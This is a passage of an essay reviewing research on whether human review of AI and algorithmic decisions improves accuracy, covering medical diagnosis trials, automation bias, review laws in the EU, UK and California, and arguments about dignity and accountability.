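Medical researchers can often check a diagnosis, whereas courts never learn what a detained defendant would have done if released. Researchers can give the same case to an AI system, to a doctor, and to a doctor who sees the system's answer, then score all three against a diagnosis other experts have already settled. In these studies, doctors usually do better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone.

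### People and AI in 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, dated January 2020 to June 2023, that reported all three scores. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues measured each difference by Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of –0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

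| Performance of the person and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g |
| --- | --- |
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | –0.23 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | –0.54 |
| The better of the two, in tasks with a fixed set of options | –0.27 |
| The better of the two, in tasks of creating something | +0.19 |

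(The last figure rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance.)

These experiments are directly relevant to mandatory review because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. As in Leli and Filskov's experiment, the gain over people alone is a reason to give staff advice, but the case for mandatory review depends on how the combination compares with the better of the two working alone. If premise 1 holds and the AI is more accurate than the person, the best single estimate of the effect of review is –0.54.

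Some medical researchers reject this baseline. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that, because regulators require human oversight, the relevant question for clinical practice is whether doctors with AI outperform doctors alone. That is the right question for a hospital that has to keep a doctor in charge, but it can't help a legislature decide whether to impose the requirement, because it assumes the requirement already exists.

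In one set of experiments in the collection, whether people improved on the AI's results depended on who was better at the task. The researchers kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same, and changed only what people had to classify. With hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was four percentage points worse than the AI alone. With photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong.

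The results behind this average varied widely between experiments, and most of that variation remains unexplained. The baseline is also slightly unfair to the combinations, because whichever of the human or the AI scored higher in a small experiment probably had some luck. Many participants were students or paid online workers, but the type of participant made no significant difference. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, the two remedies researchers had studied most, also made no significant difference.

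Vaccaro and colleagues add that a radiologist who slightly lowers overall accuracy when working with an AI could still be worth having if she prevents the worst mistakes. Few of the trials below show whether this is so, because most count all errors equally.

Two later syntheses cover only medicine. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarizes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 health care studies. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but the two together did better than either alone (complementarity) less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when they and the AI worked on a case one after the other.

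The other synthesis, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, pooled 23 studies of doctors reading scans. With AI, the share of cancers they caught rose from 66% to 79%, and the share of healthy patients they cleared rose from 82% to 87%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have cancer, that would mean 21 missed cancers instead of 34, and 117 false alarms instead of 162. However, the overall difference was not statistically significant, and the figures compare doctors using AI only with doctors working without it.

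### Microsoft's diagnostic system

AI is now much better than doctors at some kinds of diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. The agents question the patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was 83% accurate on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for doctors. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and doctors 47%.

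The system and the doctors worked through simulations of past cases, not with real patients, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish what would happen to patients. The doctors were general practitioners and general internists, each working alone. Park Jeong-min (2026), of the Korean news site iNews24, reports that there were 304 of the very hard cases, and that doctors working without textbooks or internet searches got only 22% of them right. A hospital would normally give such cases to specialists or a team, who might have done much better than 36%. This objection is weaker for the emergency cases, which are closer to what generalists see.

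The gap may also keep growing. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reports on the news site InternetUA that much of the system's improvement came from stronger underlying language models, and that Microsoft's panel added a further gain. Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled predate such models. If AI systems overtake people at more tasks, more decisions will be of the kind where human involvement lowered performance.

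The reported scores are for the system and for doctors working without it. They do not show how doctors would perform if they used it, which a hospital that requires review needs to know. Other trials have tested doctors who had access to a language model.

### Doctors with language models

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, who gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use a language model as well as the usual reference sources. Physicians with the model scored 76% on a rubric that covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. The others scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

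Goh and colleagues wondered whether the physicians didn't know how to question the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, therefore built a version of GPT-4 that wrote its own assessment, compared it with the doctor's, listed where they agreed and disagreed, and commented on both. In a trial with 70 physicians, one group scored 75% with ordinary resources and 82% after the AI gave a second opinion. A separate group scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first. The AI's own answers scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), which was not significantly better than either group's score with AI help.

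So a better-designed exchange removed most of the gap, and it rarely lowered the doctors' scores. When the AI gave a second opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. But the doctors' diagnoses influenced the AI. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) reports that the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, and in 3% when it had not. A doctor who took the AI's agreement as independent confirmation would often have been mistaken.

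The model has a much larger lead in kidney medicine. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians working alone included the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of complex written cases. With AI suggestions they did so in 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. Clinicians rarely abandoned a correct answer after seeing a wrong suggestion. They erred mainly by rejecting or overlooking correct suggestions.

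Doctors gained different shares of the AI's advantage in these trials. In the nephrology trial they gained about half, since 57.5% is roughly midway between 37.2% and 77.1%. In Goh and colleagues' trial they gained about an eighth. If doctors who reviewed MAI-DxO's diagnoses of the very hard cases also gained half of its advantage, they would be right about 60% of the time. That is far better than 36%, but the hospital would get 23 fewer correct diagnoses in every hundred than if it had used MAI-DxO's diagnoses without review.

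Trials that leave out the AI's own score can't test premise 3, but they show that AI doesn't reliably help doctors. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians had the right diagnosis among their answers in 75% of consultations with the AI and 65% without it. By contrast, a trial of 82 physicians with complex rheumatology cases found almost no difference between a certified AI tool and ordinary search tools. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that accuracy in that trial rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the AI and from 23.3% to 35.0% with the search tools. The AI group took 94 seconds per case instead of 206, so a hospital might still want the tool for its speed.

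### Why radiologists gained nothing on average

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues give the most detailed account of what goes wrong. They hired 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients and estimate the probability of various abnormalities. The radiologists read some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The AI was trained on about 250,000 labelled X-rays and did not have access to the clinical history.

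Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. By that standard, the AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists in the study. Its area under the curve was .85, compared with .5 for guessing.

Giving radiologists the AI's probabilities did not improve their average accuracy, even though their own estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's. The radiologists understood what the AI was, having read about its performance, seen 50 examples of its output and passed a comprehension test. Giving them the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

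On average, radiologists' gains with the AI in some cases cancelled out their losses in others. They did better with the AI when it gave a very low probability of an abnormality, and worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. They also did better when they had been unsure themselves, and worse when they had been confident, usually correctly, that there was no abnormality.

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence perfectly. Working in logarithms of the odds, so that evidence adds up, they fitted this equation:

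belief after seeing the AI = *d* × own belief + *b* × evidence from the AI

A perfect reasoner would have *d* and *b* both equal to 1, and would count as evidence from the AI only information he didn't already have. The radiologists' *b* was below 1, meaning they gave the AI's evidence too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's reading as if it were independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

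An invented case shows why the second mistake does more harm:

1. One patient in ten has the condition, so the odds are 1 to 9.
2. The radiologist sees a faint shadow that is three times as common in patients with the condition. The odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.
3. The AI has detected the same shadow and nothing else. It also reports 25%, so it has told her nothing new, and she should stay at 25%.
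4. If she treats its report as fresh evidence, she triples the odds again, to 9 to 9, or 50%.
5. If she also gives the AI only half the weight she should (*b* = 0.5), she multiplies the odds by the square root of 3 instead of by 3, and ends at about 37%.

Underweighting alone could not have made the radiologists' decisions worse. A radiologist who adjusts too little, but in the right direction, changes her decision only when a perfect reasoner would have changed it too. Counting the shadow twice, however, can lead her to order treatment for a healthy patient. In the example, underweighting limits the damage. A hospital that responded to these results by telling its radiologists to trust the AI more might therefore make some of their decisions worse.

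In an experiment by other researchers, people also gave AI recommendations too little weight (*Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 2026). The paper's reanalysis of the radiologists' data suggests that the radiologists did the same.

The radiologists had useful information to contribute. When Agarwal and colleagues used a simple formula to combine each radiologist's estimate with the AI's, the area under the curve rose from .85 to .88. As with the interviewers in Meehl's book, a formula combined the radiologists' information better than the radiologists did. So the premise that reviewers do not raise accuracy can be true even when they know things the AI does not. In Agarwal and colleagues' calculations, it was best to leave most cases to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's answer.

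In a discussion summarized in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring suggested that a slightly weaker AI could sometimes produce a better team if it learned from information the doctor does not already have. The doctor would then be right to treat its answer as independent. Buying the weaker AI would make sense for a hospital that had to keep a reviewer, but not for one that let the AI decide alone.

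### Trials with planted errors

Supporters of review may reply that a reviewer is there to catch the AI's errors, and that ordinary trials contain too few errors to test this. Several researchers have therefore made the AI err on purpose.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues reported a trial in which 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Participants learned beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but in the trial it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound wave also didn't match the sound.

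Participants were right 81% of the time in the first block and 58% in the last. The recordings were about equally difficult throughout, and people who first judged them without the AI did not get worse, so the AI's wrong answers caused the decline. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had deteriorated. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 said it had become less reliable.

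Making people record their own answer before seeing the AI's did not protect them, as Schlicker and colleagues had expected it would. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Participants' confidence in their own judgment fell sooner than their trust in the AI, which suggests that some blamed themselves for the disagreements.

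The same people overrode the AI too often when it was working and not often enough when it wasn't. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time and the people were right 81% of the time, so they must have rejected at least 9% of its correct answers. In the last block, they accepted 42% of its answers, all of which were wrong.

Review still has some value here as a safeguard against AI failure. When the AI failed completely and would have scored zero alone, participants still got 58% of answers right. When the AI was 90% accurate, however, their review reduced the number of correct answers by about 9 per hundred. On those figures, the gains from review would offset the losses only if the AI failed completely about 13% of the time, and a hospital would presumably notice that without having a doctor check every recording. Subtler faults are harder to notice, but they also leave a reviewer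 fewer errors to correct.

Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students, and nearly half of the 48 had no professional experience. Years of experience made no difference to the results, but few participants had much experience. They also heard the recordings without meeting the patients.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy rose with experience, from 20% among the least experienced to 25% in the middle group and 46% among the most experienced.

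A reviewer who corrects 46% of an AI's errors, which is not a bad rate, can still lower its accuracy by changing too many of its correct answers. If the AI is right 90% of the time, this reviewer has to leave at least 95% of its correct answers alone to raise its accuracy, and one who corrects 20% of its errors has to leave about 98% alone. In this study, even the most experienced radiologists departed from nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions.

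Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an AI's answers. They worked through six cases and could choose whether to consult the AI. In one case, a woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a disease of the junction between nerve and muscle. The AI proposed ALS instead and cited a test that was not in the file.

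According to Bihorac, physicians whose AI made errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose AI made none. If the whole difference came from those three cases, each error lowered the score on its case by about 23 points. An AI that erred in one case out of 20 would then lower its users' average score by only about one point. The loss in these trials depends heavily on how many errors the researchers planted, and they planted far more than a good system would make.

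Bihorac also describes a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, in which 457 American clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from case files. Their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower with a systematically biased AI than without AI. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the AI had relied on did little to restore their accuracy. This matches Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that explanations make no difference on average.

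Doctors may fail to learn that an AI is wrong even when they see their patients' outcomes. Ruslan Khusainov (2026), writing for the Russian site Medical Insider, describes two online experiments in which Aranzazu Vinas and colleagues asked 223 doctors to treat imaginary patients with an unproven drug. An AI classified each patient as likely or less likely to respond. After each decision, the doctors learned whether the patient had recovered. Many kept following the AI's classification although the recoveries contradicted it, and in one experiment they did not recognize that the drug had no effect.

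In ordinary practice, reviewers may also check less carefully as the AI improves, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did. A doctor who checks 20 results a day will find two mistakes a day if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, but only one every ten working days if it is wrong 0.5% of the time. In the Wharton discussion, Gérard Cachon, an operations professor at the school, argued that this makes careful inspection more expensive to motivate. Participants in a trial know that someone is scoring every answer, so they are probably more careful than they would be after several years in a job.

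### Combinations that did best

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) cites work on breast cancer screening in which Leibig and colleagues combined the strengths of radiologists and AI and got better results than either achieved alone. One way to combine their strengths is to divide the scans between them, so this finding doesn't necessarily support human review of every scan.

Doctors check ultrasound scans of fetuses for a missing corpus callosum, the tissue that connects the two halves of the brain. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, the AI was right 97% of the time, senior doctors 96.8%, and the two together 98.1%. The test had only 100 cases, so the improvement is about one scan. A formula averaged each doctor's stated confidence with the AI's probability, and the doctors did not review the AI's answers.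 Peng and colleagues proved that averaging is not safe in general, but it can work well when two forecasters are about equally good and tend to make different mistakes.

Human review is more promising for written text than for yes-or-no answers. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* reports how health professionals rated explanations about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. They gave high ratings for medical validity to an estimated 85% of AI drafts revised by a physician, 65% of explanations written by a physician alone and 53% of unrevised AI drafts. A physician can improve one paragraph of a draft and keep the rest, which isn't possible when overriding a yes-or-no answer.

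The table gives the scores from the trials that tested all three arrangements. Each row uses a different measure, so scores should be compared only within a row.

| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors and AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written cases (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
| Written cases (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Kidney disease, written cases | 37% | 58% | 77% |
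| Fetal ultrasound, merged by formula | 96.8% | 98.1% | 97% |
| Explanations of end-of-life care | 65% | 85% | 53% |

In the three rows where doctors used an AI that was clearly better at diagnosis than they were, the AI scored highest. Everett and colleagues' trial is the nearest to an exception, because the difference there could have been due to chance. A hospital whose doctors worked with the AI as they did in that trial might lose very little accuracy, which would make other reasons for review easier to accept.

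### Studies in ordinary practice

Almost all of this evidence comes from written cases, stored images or recordings. Doctors in a clinic can examine the patient, ask another question or wait a day, and any of these might turn up a fact the AI lacks. But they are also tired and short of time.

An AI stethoscope has produced less encouraging results in clinics than its test scores would suggest. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of the device in British primary care, described in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*. Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that clinics given the device did not diagnose significantly more heart failure overall, mainly because many doctors did not use it consistently. Patients whose doctors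 used it as intended were more likely to get a diagnosis, but doctors may have chosen to use it on patients they already suspected of having heart disease.

In another study, doctors used AI to help decide which patients needed coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence augmented decision making failed to show non inferiority* (2025) reports that the researchers could not show that AI-assisted decisions were at least about as good as clinicians' judgment alone. The AI may have done harm, or the study may have been too small to tell.

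Records from ordinary use can be just as ambiguous. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* followed radiologists who used an AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. After an initial period they disagreed with the AI much less often, and then the rate levelled off. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped checking its results. The agreement rate would be the same either way, so only the patients' later diagnoses could show which had happened.

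None of these studies in clinics measured how well the AI would have decided alone. Agarwal and colleagues note that the AI tools American regulators approve for clinical decisions typically support a doctor rather than act autonomously. Researchers can therefore easily compare doctors with and without AI, but they can seldom compare reviewed and unreviewed AI on real patients.

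## What review laws require and the reasons besides accuracy

Premise 4 is that no other purpose of review outweighs the accuracy lost. Lawmakers who require review usually appeal to rights and dignity as well as accuracy, so the requirement could still be justified even if reviewers make extra mistakes. The details of the laws also matter, because most of them do not require a person to review every case.

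### Four laws

| Law | Is review needed in every case? | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU data-protection regulation, Article 22 | Yes for significant decisions, but with three exceptions, under which people can usually only ask for it | Since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No, except for remote biometric identification | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | No, people can ask for it, with stricter rules for sensitive data | Since February 2026 |
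| California Senate Bill 1120 | Yes, whenever an insurer refuses, delays or changes care as medically unnecessary | Since January 2025 |

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result. Article 22 does not cover criminal law enforcement, but Ben Green notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that a separate EU directive applies similar restrictions there.

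Having someone sign whatever the computer produces does not avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. Official guidance, quoted by Green, requires oversight to be more than "a token gesture". In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. Rijo (2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22 in *Explaining automated decision-making*.

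The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package to simplify digital law. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, warned in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council agreed its position on the whole package in October 2026, but that negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to do so in February. The original Article 22 remains the law for now.

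The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the AI Act's oversight rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending and public benefits. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on them, and disregard or reverse any output. The rules don't require a person to examine every output, except in remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. There, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border control.

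These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring tools. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives 2 August 2028. The amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities, and does not mention any doubt about whether people can oversee these systems.

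The UK kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, and the 2025 Act replaced it. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions as long as they tell people, let them respond and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so British law no longer treats a nominal reviewer as enough.

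Of the four laws, California's comes closest to mandatory review. Health insurers may use software to process requests for treatment, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issue must make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The ban covers only decisions against the patient, which appears to leave insurers free to approve requests automatically.

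Louisiana does the opposite with parole and reviews only releases. California's arrangement is easier to defend on accuracy alone. If a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as paying for an unnecessary treatment, review helps as long as more than a quarter of the doctor's overrides are right.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green collected 41 laws, bills and official documents from around the world that say how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion. One of these, a Canadian directive, requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines it precisely.

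He argues first that people cannot do the oversight these policies require. Much of his evidence, like that already described, shows reviewers accepting wrong outputs and overriding right ones. He also argues that each type of policy fails in its own way. Restrictions on solely automated decisions have little effect on courts or child-protection agencies, where a person already makes the final decision. A right to request review afterwards puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the money or knowledge to use that right. Guidance on "meaningful" review calls for reviewers to understand the algorithm, but studies have found that explanations of an algorithm can make people trust its wrong recommendations more.

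Some of the guidance could make reviewers less accurate. According to Green, European and British regulators warn organisations that a reviewer who agrees with the algorithm too often may not count as a human decision-maker. Suppose a rule is right in 95 of 100 cases, and an agency tells its reviewers to override it in 20 of the 100 to show their independence. Even if they catch all five of the rule's mistakes, their other 15 overrides will be wrong.

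Green's first charge is somewhat too strong. He argues that people who predict less accurately than an algorithm are a poor choice to check it, because checking a prediction is harder than making one. But a reviewer who learns of a fact the rule doesn't account for, such as a hip cast, can correct that prediction without predicting better than the rule in general. Hotline staff in Allegheny County, for example, caught many faulty scores, though Green treats them as an exception.

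His second charge is that requiring oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant objected to a Wisconsin judge's use of COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. The state's supreme court knew of doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness, but allowed it as long as judges used their discretion and received a list of warnings about it. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can only improve sentences by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that may only support sentences judges would have imposed anyway.

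The warnings may not have helped either. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers gave participants the warnings that the Wisconsin court required. The warnings had no significant effect on the participants' decisions.

Green adds that oversight lets the people who chose an algorithm blame the people who use it. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial-recognition system matched him to a crime. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that facial recognition had not failed, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. According to Green, Austria's employment service praises its algorithm as objective and precise, but when people object, it calls the output only a second opinion for staff to review.

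These examples show that officials use human review to defend doubtful tools, but not that they would have given up the tools without a reviewer to point to. *Loomis* is the best evidence for the second charge, because the court cited judges' discretion as a reason for allowing the score.

Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, test how well its staff work with it, and get public approval before adopting it. He does not conclude that governments should simply remove the reviewers. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, he thinks people should decide alone. If the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, it should do most or all of the deciding, and he warns that too much human involvement could then make decisions worse. In other cases, he would have people decide unless rigorous research shows that the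 algorithm helps them.

Someone who accepts both of Green's charges might ban a score, test it more strictly or stop reviewing its output, depending on how good the score is. Critics of mandatory review who cite him only to support ending review are using half of his argument. But his default, like Wang and colleagues' critique, puts the burden of proof only on algorithms.

### Being heard and given reasons

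Even a rule that never made a mistake might leave people feeling wronged. Alonzo Allen came before the Louisiana parole board and could say that his score might be wrong and describe what he had done in prison, while Calvin Alexander got a letter instead. People who defend hearings think that anyone facing a serious decision should know the case against them, be able to answer it and learn the reasons for the result. Green notes that automated systems often give people no notice and no real chance to inspect or challenge what happened.

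In his 1979 article on improper linear models, Dawes describes overhearing a young woman complain that it was "horribly unfair" for a psychology department to reject her on mere numbers, without an interview. She asked how they could tell what she was like. Dawes's answer was that they couldn't, and that they couldn't have told from an interview either. He thought it was more important for an institution to treat people fairly than to deal with them face to face.

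This is a good answer if she wanted an interview to get a better prediction, but a weaker one if she wanted somebody to listen to her and explain the decision. An interview could have given her that even if it didn't improve the department's predictions.

A simple rule can often provide better reasons for a decision than a person can. A prison could tell Alexander exactly which facts made his score moderate and how many points each one added. A board member who combines everything in his head may not know what decided the matter, and may give a reason that merely sounds good. But a rule's reasons can be accurate and still unsatisfying. An offender who learns that he scored badly because he lived apart from a parent before he was 16 may fairly ask why that should count against him. The answer that it improves the prediction is true, but it does not explain why he deserves the result.

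### Treating people as individuals

Loomis also complained that COMPAS judged him by statistics about other people. As a claim about prediction, this repeats Allport's objection, and Grove and Meehl's reply also applies here. But many people make this complaint for reasons other than prediction. Green describes a widely held principle that government decisions should respond to each person's circumstances, and cites the argument that justice requires human judgment when a decision involves ethical questions.

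Solove and Matsumi develop this argument for sentencing. Whether a defendant committed the crime is a matter of fact, but no sentence is correct in that way, because its length depends on what punishment is for. An algorithm can estimate how likely someone is to reoffend, but it cannot determine how much weight that risk should have relative to mercy or what the crime deserves. They also worry that people who use numbers will neglect whatever is hard to measure. Green cites experiments that support this worry, in which judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight relative to other considerations when they saw risk scores in simulated cases.

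As with other goals that a prediction leaves out, this is a better argument against letting a score set a sentence than for having a judge review the score. A legislature or a judge can decide how much risk should matter and still use the most accurate prediction available. Solove and Matsumi have little faith in review themselves. They cite Green's evidence against it and quote other scholars mocking the "slap a human in it" approach. Their argument mostly supports leaving some decisions entirely to people.

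Another argument for human review is that inconsistency between people limits the harm from bias, because a biased judge affects only his own cases, while a biased algorithm can apply the same bias across a whole country. This is a danger when many employers or courts buy the same product. But consistent bias is easier to find and fix. Researchers measured the bias in the hospital cost score and helped to reduce it, which nobody could do for thousands of doctors who were each biased slightly differently.

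### Someone answerable, and public acceptance

Another reason for review is that someone should be accountable for the outcome. Andrew Parsons, the Virginia physician who thinks doctors are still better at choosing treatments, argues this with Adam Rodman of Harvard in a commentary described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). In their view, choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should take, and clinical trials often leave out people with several illnesses or difficult circumstances. They think good doctors therefore often depart from the textbook treatment, and that someone has to be accountable when they do. They argue that a doctor who will be held responsible, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

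The prospect of blame can change how people weigh their options without improving their decisions. Kentucky judges, for instance, seem to have required money bail more often when they alone would take the blame. A doctor who fears being sued may order tests the patient does not need.

Who is held responsible also matters. Green argues that review tends to move responsibility from the people who bought or designed an algorithm to front-line staff who had no say in its purchase or design. If a hospital's AI misses a tumour and a doctor with 40 seconds per scan misses it too, blaming the doctor gives the patient someone to sue but does little to prevent the next mistake. The hospital's managers could answer for the system without reviewing any scans, but they could not tell the patient why this treatment suited her, which is a large part of what Parsons and Rodman mean by accountability.

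Some people defend review by arguing that the public will not accept decisions made by machines. Green cites research in which people found algorithms' decisions less trustworthy and fair than human ones, and found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. Protesters have carried signs reading "Families over Algorithms". Agencies have practical reasons to care, since a child-protection service works better when families cooperate. But if people accept decisions only because they believe someone is checking them, and the reviewer approves everything, the agency has gained their cooperation by misleading them.

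Dawes, Faust and Meehl reply to ethical objections of this kind by pointing out that extra errors harm people. If a hospital lets doctors overrule a formula because it considers relying on the formula dehumanising, and more patients die as a result, those patients have been harmed too. They are harder to notice than a person who complains of being treated as a number, because usually nobody can tell which of them the formula would have saved.

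This reply doesn't work against a reviewer who approves everything, because he adds no errors. But he also provides none of the benefits, since he doesn't listen, has no reasons of his own to give, and hasn't considered the person as an individual. Parsons and Rodman similarly consider a doctor's responsibility real only if the doctor still reasons about the decision and has a stake in how it turns out. The Pennsylvania parole board, which nearly always followed its interviewers, seems not to have met that standard. A reviewer can provide these benefits only if he is willing to change decisions, and that willingness also makes it possible for him to add errors.

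### What the bail hearings were worth

The bail study by Angelova and colleagues gives a rough measure of the harm from review. Judges there released about 830 of every 1,000 defendants, and the misconduct rate among those released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the rule. As a result, about 20 more people missed a court date or were arrested again. Because the rule would have released just as many people, about 20 defendants who would have done neither stayed in jail in their place.

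Both sides can therefore appeal to dignity. The hearings were supposed to treat people as individuals, including the 20 who are needlessly in jail because of the review. Someone who thinks that a person's liberty should never depend on a formula has to explain why those 20 are better off with the review.

The hearings were brief video calls in which judges seldom asked the defendant anything, so they also provided very little of what defenders of review value, though a named judge was responsible for each decision. Defending the hearings as they were means accepting one needless detention, and one extra missed court date or arrest, for every 50 defendants. That seems too much harm for so little benefit, and premise 4 holds for these hearings.

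The case for review would be stronger if the hearings were better. Suppose the court spent 20 minutes with each of the 1,000 defendants, listened to him and explained its decision, and the number of extra errors stayed at 20. Some people would accept those errors in exchange for real hearings, especially if most of the extra misconduct consisted of missed court dates, and no study of accuracy could prove them wrong. But 830 of the defendants would go home either way, and most of them would probably rather leave at once than spend 20 minutes with a judge.

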